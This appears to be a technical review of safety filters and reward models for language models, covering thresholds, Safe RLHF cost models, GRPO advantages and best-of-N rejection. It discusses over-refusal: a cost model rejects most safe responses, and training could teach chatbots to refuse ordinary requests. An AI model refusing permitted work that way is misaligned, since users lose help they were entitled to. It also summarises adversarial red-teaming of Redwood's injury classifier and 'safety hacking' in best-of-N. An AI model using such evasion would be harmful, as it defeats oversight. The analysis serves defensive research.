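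Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to the strict threshold, but they don't settle whether other tasks would allow one. A story can usually continue in many harmless ways, so the system can discard a quarter of the harmless sentences and still find a good one. But a question about mixing cleaning products may have only a few answers that are both useful and safe.

### What adversarial training changed

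The attacks were stories that people considered injurious but the classifier scored as harmless. Contractors first wrote them by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, contractors used an editing tool that suggested word changes to lower the score. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

After all three rounds, the average time contractors took to find a new failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also seemed somewhat less severe, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier.

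Reliability on ordinary stories did not measurably change. The first classifier already missed only two injuries in the test set, so even 100,000 labelled sentences were too few to show an improvement. The training also did not remove blatant failures. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers found a sentence that passed the final test even though a character's heart explodes in it. The project fell short of its original aim, which Redwood describes in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* as a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury.

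A filter's low failure rate on ordinary prompts does not show how well it will work against people trying to defeat it, so developers need to test the two cases separately.

### A threshold or a weighted sum

A developer could instead add each response's safety and quality scores and return the response with the highest total. Suppose the drain prompt has two candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 on both safety and quality.

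| | Safety | Quality | Sum | Passes a safety threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear steps for the mixture that gives off poisonous gas | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 | No |
| B: a vague suggestion to call a plumber | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.18 | Yes |

The sum selects A because its higher quality outweighs its lower safety. The threshold filter removes A before the ranking by quality, and returns B. If B also recommended the mixture and scored 0.30 for safety, the filter would return nothing, but the sum would still select one of the two.

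Setting a minimum total does not solve the problem. With a minimum of 1.2, A would pass and B would fail.

Giving safety more weight helps, but only up to a point. If safety has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, A wins when

0.30w + 0.95(1 − w) > 0.98w + 0.20(1 − w)

which holds for any w below about 0.52. A weight of 0.6 would therefore be enough for this pair. But a large enough advantage in quality can always make up for some loss of safety, up to (1 − w)/w when both scores run from 0 to 1. At w = 0.9, that is a loss of 0.11. Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, so with them there is no limit on the loss of safety either.

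The order of the steps also matters. A filter that ranked by quality first and tested only the top response would choose A, reject it and return nothing, even though B was acceptable.

There is still a good argument for a weighted sum. Suppose the value of releasing a response is its quality q minus a cost C multiplied by the probability that it is unsafe:

value = q − C(1 − s)

Here s is the probability that the response is safe. The formula is a weighted sum of quality and safety, and the filter can reject every candidate because abstaining has a value of zero. With C = 9, A has a value of 0.95 − 6.30 = −5.35 and B has a value of 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, so the filter correctly releases B. No response with s below 0.89 can have a positive value, however high its quality.

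In theory, this rule is better than a fixed threshold, because a very useful response can justify slightly more risk than a useless one. But it works only if s is a calibrated probability and if quality and harm are on the same scale. With a threshold, the safety score only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable responses at one point, and the quality score only has to rank the responses that pass. A developer can also change the threshold without any retraining, and Thoppilan and colleagues suggest doing so for applications with different risks.

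### What a threshold costs

A strict threshold rejects good responses along with bad ones. Readers of Redwood's stories rarely noticed, because the system generated another sentence, but sometimes it rejected all 100 attempts and returned nothing. An empty result was reasonable for some of these prompts, such as one that ended with a searing pain shooting through the narrator. Other prompts were harmless, including an encyclopedia-style passage about eye colour and a scene in which an angler feels a tug on the line.

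If the classifier rejected harmless sentences independently at a rate of 25%, it would almost never reject 100 in a row. Something in these prompts must have raised the score of every continuation. When a prompt has this effect, sampling more responses does little to help the user. Google lists a similar known limitation for Gemini, which may not respond to a reasonable prompt because it misinterprets the prompt as inappropriate.

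A threshold also treats nearly identical scores very differently. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps a dull response at 0.91 and discards an excellent one at 0.89, even if the difference is only noise in the classifier. Yes-or-no labels make this worse because they ignore severity. The filter would reject a response with a 20% chance of being mildly offensive but pass one with a 5% chance of causing a death. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels could not express differences in severity.

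Filtering also requires extra sampling. Redwood's classifiers rejected about 25% of randomly chosen sentences but 50–60% of those the system generated while resampling, because it spent most of its attempts on difficult prompts. For example, suppose nine prompts in ten have a pass rate of 80% and the tenth has a pass rate of 10%. A random sentence fails 27% of the time. But on average the nine easy prompts together need about 11 attempts and the hard one needs 10, so about 53% of all attempts fail.

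At the rates Redwood measured, each released sentence took about 2 to 2.5 attempts on average. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% would take about 63 attempts on average, and the system would return nothing 37% of the time. Each extra attempt is also another chance for the filter to release an unsafe response.

### A fallback that still answers

Returning nothing is a poor result for someone with a legitimate question. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (2026) describes a more recent system for models that take both images and text. The system checks a single draft instead of several candidates, and its explicit fallback is a restricted answer rather than a flat refusal.

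The system first screens the request and, if it doesn't need inspection, gives the user the model's draft unchanged. Otherwise, a verifier checks the draft against a release condition. If the draft passes, the system releases it. If it fails, the same model writes a new answer under an instruction that limits harmful detail and specifies a permitted alternative. For the drain prompt, the instruction might rule out mixing products and allow advice about a plunger.

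The verifier judges the draft as well as the request, so a harmless answer to a suspicious-looking question can still reach the user. But the first screening step can also fail, because a dangerous draft goes straight to the user if the request looks harmless. The release rule also doesn't require a second check of the restricted answer, so its safety depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

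## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: safety scores trained on comparisons and labels

LaMDA and Redwood's classifier learned about safety from labels on single responses, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons between responses. In 2023, the Llama 2 and Safe RLHF projects each collected both kinds of judgment and trained a single safety score on them. They used these scores in reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, but a filter could apply the same scores to finished responses.

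### Llama 2's safety reward model

Llama 2 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts they thought might provoke an unsafe response, then chose the safer of two responses from different versions of the model. They also recorded whether each response was safe.

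In 35% of the comparisons, both responses were unsafe, so the annotator could only pick the less dangerous one. In another 47%, both responses were safe. Only 18% of the comparisons paired a safe response with an unsafe one.

Touvron and colleagues trained the reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and added an auxiliary loss that used the safety labels to teach it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They tested the model with and without the auxiliary loss, counting an unsafe response as caught if its score was below 0.5 after the sigmoid (equivalently, below zero before it).

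| | Share of comparisons | Without the auxiliary loss | With the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly: one safe, one unsafe | 18% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly: both safe | 47% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly: both unsafe | 35% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly: all | 100% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe responses caught | – | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Pairwise accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, but the share of unsafe responses the model missed fell from 27% to under 10%.

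Comparison training seems to carry some absolute signal, given the 73.0%, even though a loss that depends only on score differences leaves the position of zero arbitrary. One network scores the responses to every prompt, and refusals of different dangerous requests look much alike. When an unsafe response loses a comparison, training probably also lowers the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

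The figure alone is weak evidence. A model that scored every response below zero would catch 100% of the unsafe ones, and Touvron and colleagues do not report how many safe responses fell below zero. Part of the rise to 90.4% could also come from lower scores for all responses. Their other test is more convincing. Three annotators rated individual responses on a seven-point scale, and the scores of both reward models agreed well with the ratings. The helpfulness model's loss did not use the safety labels, so its agreement must have come from comparisons. But agreement on average does not show that a particular cut-off is reliable for a single response.

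### What the 0.15 cut-off does

During reinforcement learning, Touvron and colleagues combined the two reward models with a rule:

reward = safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. On all other prompts, the cut-off determines which score the response receives, rather than removing the response as LaMDA's threshold did.

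On Meta's safety test set, the cut-off had a precision of 0.89 (89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (it flagged 55% of the unsafe responses). If the test set has the same mix of pairs as the table, 44% of its responses are unsafe. Out of 1,000 responses, the cut-off would catch 242 of the 440 unsafe ones, miss 198, and wrongly flag about 30 of the 560 safe ones.

A cut-off of 0.5 would catch many more unsafe responses, but it would presumably flag more safe ones too. Each false alarm replaces a harmless response's helpfulness reward with a low safety score, which could teach the model to refuse ordinary requests. Llama 2's precision of 0.89 also depends on the test prompts being provocative. If 2% of responses to untagged prompts are unsafe and Llama 2's cut-off makes errors at the same rates, only 17% of the responses it flags will be unsafe.

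The tag can therefore matter more than the cut-off. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up. The response explains the steps and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. It receives the safety score if the prompt is tagged, but the helpfulness score if it isn't, because 0.21 is above the cut-off.

Touvron and colleagues also used best-of-N to select training data, and trained the model to imitate the top-scoring response to each prompt. The procedure they describe has no minimum score, so when every sample is unsafe, the model still trains on the least bad one as an example of a good answer.

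### Safe RLHF and the response at zero

In *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) put the boundary between safe and unsafe responses explicitly into the training loss. Their annotators first labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

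The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, whose score is higher for more harmful responses. If response a is more harmful than response b, the comparison contributes the usual pairwise loss, −ln σ(c_a − c_b), where c_a and c_b are the responses' costs.

To use the labels, Dai and colleagues imagine a response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. It serves as a reference item, and nobody has to write it. A harmful response with cost c should beat it in a contest of harmfulness, which has probability σ(c), and a harmless one should lose, which has probability σ(−c). If t is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, both expressions equal σ(t · c). The full loss for a pair is

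L(cost) = −ln σ(c_a − c_b) − ln σ(t_a c_a) − ln σ(t_b c_b)

For two of the harmful drain responses, the comparison term raises the cost of the worse one and lowers the cost of the one with the open window. The two label terms raise both costs. If both costs start at zero, the worse response's cost rises first. The comparison term's effect on the other cost then weakens, so its label term can raise it, and both costs end up above zero.

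A cost model trained on data from the whole project correctly ranked 70.4% of test pairs and correctly classified 85.8% of responses as safe or unsafe. Ranking was hard for people too, since the annotators agreed on only 66.5% of safety judgments.

Dai and colleagues used the cost model to train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Training gives the cost more weight when the average is above the limit and less when it is below. This method requires a cost with a meaningful zero, because a purely relative cost would not show whether the chatbot had met the limit. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as the changing weight did.

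A limit on the average cost can still let harmful responses through. Costs of −3, −3, −3 and 5 average −1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the last response is clearly harmful. The researchers would have preferred to apply the limit to every response, but that is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. A filter can do this by checking each response as it arrives.

Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The cost model caused only part of this drop, because from the second round the researchers also wrote new prompts to attack the chatbot and added them to the training data.

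Safe RLHF also tested replacing the cost model with a safety classifier and using the classifier's raw scores as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less, according to comparisons judged by GPT-4, probably because yes-or-no labels ignore severity. The comparisons used to train the cost model include that information, so the chatbot can improve even while all its responses are still harmful.

### Whether ranking two safe responses makes one look unsafe

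Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this use of comparisons has a structural flaw. When two responses are both harmless, an annotator must still rank one as more harmful, and the loss then raises that response's cost. With enough comparisons, they say, the cost will rise above zero and the model will classify a harmless response as unsafe.

They support this with a small example. The safer of two harmless responses has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other has a cost of c. There are K responses, which give K labels but N = K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The part of the loss that depends on c is

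L(c) = −N ln σ(c + 0.9) − K ln σ(−c)

Five responses give ten comparisons, so the comparison term has twice the weight of the label term. The loss is then smallest when c is about 0.1, just on the unsafe side. The imbalance grows with more responses.

The Safe RLHF loss, however, counts labels differently. Each comparison comes with the labels of both its responses, so ten comparisons bring 20 label terms, and the ratio of label terms to comparisons stays the same however many responses there are. In the example, the label term for c should therefore have weight N instead of K. The loss is then smallest when σ(c) = σ(−c − 0.9), which gives c = −0.45, so the response stays on the safe side.

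The example also depends on fixing the safer response's cost at −0.9. In real training that cost can fall, and both its label and the comparison push it down. The ranking only requires one cost to be higher than the other, so both can be negative. Costs of −5 and −10, for example, satisfy the two labels and the ranking almost perfectly, with a total loss of 0.013.

A second example in the paper appears to have a sign error. The paper calculates a loss of 12.2 for a model that correctly assigns costs of −0.92 to a safe response and 2.61 to an unsafe one, and concludes that the loss over-penalises correct answers. However, the calculation treats the safe response as the winner of the comparison, whereas in Dai and colleagues' data the winner is the more harmful response. With the order corrected, the loss is 0.44.

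The classification term therefore resolves the objection when the labels and rankings are consistent. But if annotators label one response harmless and still rank it as more harmful than a response labelled harmful, the loss for that pair is smallest when both costs are zero. In that case comparisons do weaken the labels, because the annotations are inconsistent.

A real cost model can still classify safe responses as unsafe, and Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model did so very often. They had the Safe RLHF chatbot and their own chatbot respond to 1,000 prompts, then scored every response with both systems' cost models. Human experts then checked the responses that each cost model had accepted.

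| Responses from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 842 |

At least 714 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's responses were safe, but its own cost model accepted no more than 86 of them, or 12%. The responses it accepted were about as likely to be safe as those the other model accepted. A filter using this cost model at a threshold of zero would rarely release an unsafe response, but it would reject most safe ones.

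The cost model seems to react to alarming words. When a user wanted sensitive information from government databases, the cost model classified a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called social engineering dangerous and unethical. On XSTest, a public benchmark with many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the cost model counted only 14 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's refusals as correct, while human reviewers counted 179.

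These results do not show that the comparisons caused the problem. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on labels alone, but they also started from a different base model and used 2,500 specially chosen examples. Some of these were safe responses containing sensitive words, the kind of response the Safe RLHF model got wrong. Isolating the effect of the comparisons would require training two cost models on the same data, one with the comparison term and one without.

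The comparison of the finished chatbots also mixes several causes. People judged the new chatbot's response more harmless than the Safe RLHF chatbot's in 677 cases and less harmless in 455. Pandit and colleagues also changed the data and the way training penalises high costs, so this result does not test the same thing as Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier alone did worse, and the two need not conflict.

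Their paper also proposes a best-of-N rule. With r for a response's helpfulness, c for its cost and d for the highest permitted cost, the rule returns the response with the largest value of

r − λ · max(c − d, 0)

If at least one candidate is within the cost limit, a large enough λ guarantees that the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. If no candidate is within the limit, the rule still returns a response, but the guarantee does not apply.

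### Changing the standard instead of the response

Llama 2 and Safe RLHF each have one boundary between safe and unsafe, which reflects their annotators' instructions. Developers often need different boundaries. A game studio's policy might allow blood and dead bodies but ban severed limbs, while a language-learning app's would allow much less. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) built the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation.

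CSRM is a language model with 8 billion parameters. It computes the probability that its next word is "safe" or "unsafe", and its score is the log-odds:

s = ln [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

A score of zero means that the two answers are equally likely. The classification loss is −ln P(correct label), an absolute judgment of one response under one policy. The reward loss compares the scores of the same response under a lenient policy and a strict one:

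L(reward) = −ln σ(s(lenient) − s(strict))

(The paper prints the difference in reverse order, but its results show higher scores under permissive policies, as expected.) As with an ordinary comparison, adding a constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so the classification loss has to set the zero point. The model learns from the comparison how the score should change when the standard changes. Training also included ordinary comparisons between responses, from the Safe RLHF data.

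To make pairs of policies, Jiang and colleagues asked a language model to list common types of violation within a category, such as severed body parts within violence, and to order them by severity. A language model then wrote a series of guidelines, each banning the most severe types up to some point in the list and allowing the rest. A guideline that banned more types should therefore be stricter.

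The written guidelines did not always follow this plan, so the researchers tested each pair on up to 200 conversations that violated the category's standard guideline. Every response that failed the lenient guideline was supposed to fail the strict one too, and they kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that this happened more than 95% of the time. Even with no exceptions, passing this test requires at least 59 responses that fail the lenient guideline. Two guidelines that flag the same responses would also pass, so the test shows only that one guideline is at least as strict as the other. In a manual check of 100 pairs that passed, 85% had the intended order.

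Jiang and colleagues also varied the policies used for classification. For each conversation, a language model proposed one new rule that the response would break and another that it would satisfy. The researchers added these rules to some policies and randomly removed other rules, so the same response could be safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

The table shows how much each kind of training data contributed. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE. BeaverTails uses familiar safety categories, while CoSApien and DynaBench test unfamiliar policies.

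| | BeaverTails F1 | BeaverTails calibration error | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (a standard safety classifier) | 0.839 | 0.119 | 0.840 | 0.169 | 0.131 |
| CSRM without either addition | 0.898 | 0.056 | 0.824 | 0.141 | 0.668 |
| + ordered guidelines | 0.910 | 0.049 | 0.815 | 0.123 | 0.692 |
| + varied rules (full CSRM) | 0.911 | 0.017 | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.758 |

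The full model was clearly better calibrated than Llama Guard 3, and it adapted much better to unfamiliar policies. In this table, the varied rules reduced the calibration error more than the ordered guidelines did on both datasets, although Jiang and colleagues credit the guidelines with most of the improvement. On a third dataset, WildGuardMix, the ordered guidelines lowered the error from 0.057 to 0.033, and the varied rules then raised it to 0.047.

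The ordered guidelines mattered more for comparisons. Accuracy on human comparisons from the Safe RLHF data rose from 66.1% to 76.6% when the researchers added these guidelines, and barely changed with the varied rules.

CSRM does not fully follow the written policy. Jiang and colleagues took responses that violated a single category and scored them under three policies. With the category included, CSRM flagged 84% as unsafe. With a rule that explicitly allowed the content, it flagged about 14%. With the category deleted, it still flagged about 72%, although nothing in the policy now banned the content. A developer who wants to permit something should therefore explicitly allow it in the policy and check the results against labelled examples.

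### When every response in the group fails

A training method can discard a reward model's zero point even when that zero is reliable. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each prompt, paired some of the five best with some of the five worst, and trained a chatbot on the ratios of their rewards. If all 100 responses were unsafe, the chatbot would learn to prefer the least bad ones.

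Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has the same problem. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is positive if training should make the response more likely and negative if it should make it less likely. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EmoGavel*, use the standard formula:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

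A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose that a reward below zero means a response is unsafe.

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2, −1 (all unsafe) | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 (all safe) | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |
| −2, −2, −2, −2 (all unsafe) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −3, −2, −2, 2 (only the last is safe) | −0.9, −0.4, −0.4, +1.7 |

The first two groups produce the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward. Training therefore makes the unsafe response with a reward of −1 more likely, just as it makes the safe response with a reward of 3 more likely. The rewards in the third group provide no training signal, even though every response was unsafe.

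Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences. Rewards of −2.01, −2, −2 and −1.99 give almost the same advantages as the first group, so noise in the reward model can have as much influence as a real difference.

Subtracting the mean is less harmful than these examples suggest. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so training cannot make every response less likely, and subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of training over many samples. If a safe response such as a refusal appears in the group, as in the last row, it gets a large positive advantage. The danger is greatest on prompts where safe responses are so rare that most groups contain none. If 5% of responses are safe, a group of eight has no safe response 66% of the time.

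*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), assumes that each reward is either 1 or 0 and considers only groups that contain both, since the others have no effect on training. It proves that, on average, a successful response gets too small an advantage on prompts where success is rare, and a failed response gets too small a penalty on prompts where failure is rare.

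For example, suppose 99% of responses to a prompt are safe. An unsafe response should have an advantage of −0.99 relative to the true average, before any division by the standard deviation. If it is the only unsafe response in a group of eight, the group's mean is 0.875, so its advantage is −0.875. Training therefore penalizes rare failures slightly too little.

Yang and colleagues' correction keeps a running estimate, based on earlier batches, of how often the model succeeds, and uses it to give more weight to difficult prompts and less to easy ones. The method improved results in mathematics and programming, but they did not test it on safety. Changing the weights cannot help a group whose advantages are all zero. With graded safety scores, extra weight on difficult prompts could even strengthen the push towards the least-bad response.

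Another option is to subtract the mean of a whole batch of prompts, as Jiang and colleagues did in a second experiment with a method called REINFORCE++. Suppose a batch contains the group with rewards of −3, −2, −2 and −1 and another group with rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The batch mean is 0.5, so the response with a reward of −1 has an advantage of −0.6 instead of +1.4. A group with four equal rewards of −2 would also get negative advantages. Subtracting the batch mean works only if the reward model puts different prompts on a shared scale. The judgment is also still relative to the batch. If most of the batch is unsafe, the better unsafe responses will again have positive advantages.

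Huang and colleagues deal directly with groups in which every response fails. Their model watches a video and chooses which of two descriptions better captures a person's emotions. It samples four answers, and if all four are wrong, the system adds the correct answer to the group. The wrong answers then get an advantage of −u and the correct one gets +u, where

u = 1 − (the model's probability of the correct answer)

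If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, then u is 0.8. The correction gets stronger as that probability falls.

Assigning the advantages directly is important because just adding a safe response with a reward of 2 to the group of −3, −2, −2 and −1 would give a mean of −1.2. The unsafe response with a reward of −1 would still be above the mean, so training would make it slightly more likely.

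In Huang and colleagues' tests, the repair raised average accuracy on descriptions with deliberately inserted errors from 81.5% to 82.1%. When they changed the reward for a wrong choice to zero, the repair raised the average from 85.6% to 88.2%.

Their task has only two possible answers, and the system can tell which is correct. To use the repair for safety, a developer would need to supply an acceptable response for each prompt, such as advice to clear the drain with a plunger. Adding the same refusal every time would be easier, but it might teach the model to refuse whenever a prompt looks difficult. The system would also need a threshold to detect when every response in the group had failed.

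## Best-of-N sampling with an option to reject every response

When every response in a set fails, the set can mislead training, and it leaves a best-of-N filter with no acceptable response to choose. Rho and Lee tried to prevent this by letting annotators reject both responses in a pair, when normally they would have to pick one. The reward model learns from these rejections as well as from the preferences.

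### The outside option

Economists call the choice to take none of the products on offer an outside option. In discrete-choice theory, each option has a utility made up of a fixed part and a random error, and a person picks the option with the highest utility. Rho and Lee give response i to prompt x the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ

where rᵢ is the response's average appeal and εᵢ is the error. Rejecting everything has the utility C(x) + ε₀, where C(x) is how appealing a response to that prompt must be before a typical annotator accepts it.

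They assume that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of choosing response i is then

P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(C(x)) + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(C(x)), and writing sᵢ for rᵢ − C(x), gives the softmax with rejection as a reference item that scores zero. Zero is the acceptance threshold because an annotator who saw only a response with that score would accept it half the time.

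The reward model learns the scores sᵢ by minimising −ln P(the annotator's choice). When the annotator rejects everything, training lowers every score. If the four drain responses all score 0, a rejection produces a gradient of 0.2 on each score, or 0.8 in total, compared with at most 0.01 for the calibrated softmax in the earlier example.

An annotator who picks one of two responses does not reveal whether the other was also acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had people in Malaysia judge each of three responses separately as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. On one prompt, no response had majority support.

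### Datasets that discard "neither"

Annotators for some preference datasets can already reject both responses. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia had annotators choose among six degrees of preference between two responses, or select "Neither response is valid" if both were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers then excluded every "neither" rating from the data.

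This made sense for their purpose, because they evaluated their reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Knowing that both responses were bad would not have helped. The dataset keeps some absolute information, because annotators also rated each response for helpfulness.

Even if the "neither" labels are kept, a score of zero might not separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. The annotator instructions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reserve this label for egregious failures. If both responses have room for improvement but neither contains a critical error, the annotator has to pick a winner. A model trained on these choices would learn a threshold between terrible and mediocre responses, which is too low for most filters.

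Changing the share of "neither" labels also moves the line. A developer might do this to balance the classes, for example by repeating rare rejections. Let Q(i) and Q(0) be the original shares of choices that went to response i and to "none", and let H(i) and H(0) be their shares in the rebalanced data. Rho and Lee give the learned score as

s′ᵢ = sᵢ + ln[H(i)/Q(i)] − ln[H(0)/Q(0)]

Suppose annotators choose "none" 10% of the time and each of two responses 45% of the time, and the developer rebalances the data so that each of the three choices makes up a third. Every score then falls by 1.5. A response with a true score of 1, which annotators would accept 73% of the time, gets −0.5, so the filter rejects it. In the extreme case, where the developer discards all the rejections, H(0) is zero, the shift is infinite, and the data no longer show where acceptable responses end and unacceptable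 ones begin.

Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing, although a developer who knows the shares could also subtract the shift afterwards. Collecting more difficult prompts does not cause this bias, as long as the developer selects them before seeing the annotators' choices.

### Why more samples mean more false acceptances

Even with the rejection threshold in the right place, a reward model will score some unsafe responses above it. Suppose a filter wrongly passes 2% of unsafe responses, and its errors are independent. If all N responses to a prompt are unsafe, the filter passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.98^N, which is 28% for 16 responses and 48% for 32.

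Usually some of the responses are safe. Let p be the probability that a response is safe, g the share of safe responses that pass and f the share of unsafe responses that pass. Each sample then passes with probability a = pg + (1 − p)f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of success into the probability that something passes and the share of passing responses that are correct. The same split gives the chance of a false acceptance, for a filter that releases the first response to pass:

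P(safe release) = [1 − (1 − a)^N] · pg/a

P(false acceptance) = [1 − (1 − a)^N] · (1 − p)f/a

N appears only in the first factor, so extra samples make the filter more likely to release a response without making that response more likely to be safe.

For example, suppose g is 90% and f is 2%. On an easy prompt, where 90% of responses are safe, false acceptances never exceed 0.25%. The table shows a hard prompt, where 1% of responses are safe. Its last row gives the average value per prompt if nine prompts in ten are easy, with a safe release scored as 1 and an unsafe one as −9.

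| Number of samples | 1 | 3 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt: safe release | 1% | 3% | 12% | 19% |
| Hard prompt: false acceptance | 2% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Average value, all prompts | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The best number of samples here is three, because by then the filter has released a response to almost every easy prompt. Further samples go mainly to hard prompts, where most of the responses that pass are unsafe. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a similar pattern when models resampled computer programs until one passed a set of tests. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

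A response that took many attempts to find is generally more likely to have passed the filter by mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, gives the probability that a passing answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance of a correct answer, ε is the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ is the overall pass rate. If ε is 2% and every correct answer passes, a passing answer is wrong 6% of the time when one answer in four passes, but 63% of the time when one in 32 does. The paper's measurements also show more false passes among answers that took more attempts.

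Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring response rather than the first to pass, so a safe response can still beat an unsafe one that passes. Rho and Lee show that this does not help much on hard prompts. If the number of acceptable responses stays the same, adding an unacceptable one can cause a false acceptance but can never undo one, because the added response replaces the winner only if it scores higher. On a hard prompt, almost every extra sample is unacceptable, so false acceptances increase with N.

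Unsafe selections can also become more likely on easy prompts as N grows. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an example for a filter that applies a safety threshold and then ranks by reward. The model nearly always writes a safe response, but with probability ε it writes an unsafe one that passes the threshold and earns a higher reward. Best-of-N returns an unsafe response whenever the samples include one, so the probability of returning one is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1%, this probability is 15% for 16 samples and 28% for 32, even though the safety score is wrong about only one response in a hundred.

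Checking each response several times may not help. If each check independently has a 2% chance of passing an unsafe response, a majority vote over three checks passes only about 0.1% of unsafe responses. But if the filter passes the same 2% of unsafe responses on every check, the vote still passes 2%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that repeated checks of one candidate are not independent.

### A threshold that rises with N

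Rho and Lee compensate for extra samples by raising the threshold. Let F(t) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score t or less. A single response fails to exceed zero with probability F(0). The highest of N independent scores fails to exceed t with probability F(t)^N. For the best of N responses to fail as often as a single response would at a threshold of zero, the new threshold t(N) must satisfy

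F(t(N))^N = F(0)

F(t(N)) = F(0)^(1/N)

If the result is negative, they use zero instead.

Suppose 2% of responses to hard prompts score above zero, so F(0) = 0.98. For 16 samples, F(t(16)) must be 0.98^(1/16) = 0.9987, so 0.13% of responses may exceed the threshold. If the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, their mean is −2.05, and the threshold is 0.97 for 16 samples and 1.17 for 32. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the thresholds were 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

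They took the distribution F from 500 candidate prompts with 150 responses each. A prompt counted as hard if a statistical test at the 1% level showed that fewer than 5% of its responses would score above zero, which means that at most one of its 150 responses could do so. At most one response in 4,800 can therefore exceed the threshold for 32 samples. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, no more than 16 of the 75,000 responses would exceed it. Most of the prompts were probably not hard, so the threshold may depend on the scores of only a few responses.

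Another weakness is that the calibration uses the reward model's own scores to identify hard prompts. If the model wrongly scores ten unsafe responses to a prompt above zero, that prompt does not count as hard. The calibration therefore leaves out the prompts where the model makes the most false acceptances. Human labels on some of the responses would correct this.

### The film-review experiment

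Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, with no safety data and no human annotators. They had a language model with 270 million parameters continue the openings of reviews, and they counted a response as acceptable if a sentiment classifier gave it a probability above 50% of being positive.

To simulate annotators, the researchers rescaled the classifier's probability to run from −1 to 1 and gave "none" a score of 0. They then added Gumbel noise to all three scores and recorded the highest-scoring option as the annotator's choice. The noise was large compared with the scores, so by the choice formula, a simulated annotator would reject both responses only 58% of the time when both had the worst possible score, and 16% of the time when both had the best. The researchers trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices. Because the noise came from the same distribution the model assumes,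 the experiment can't show whether real annotators choose this way.

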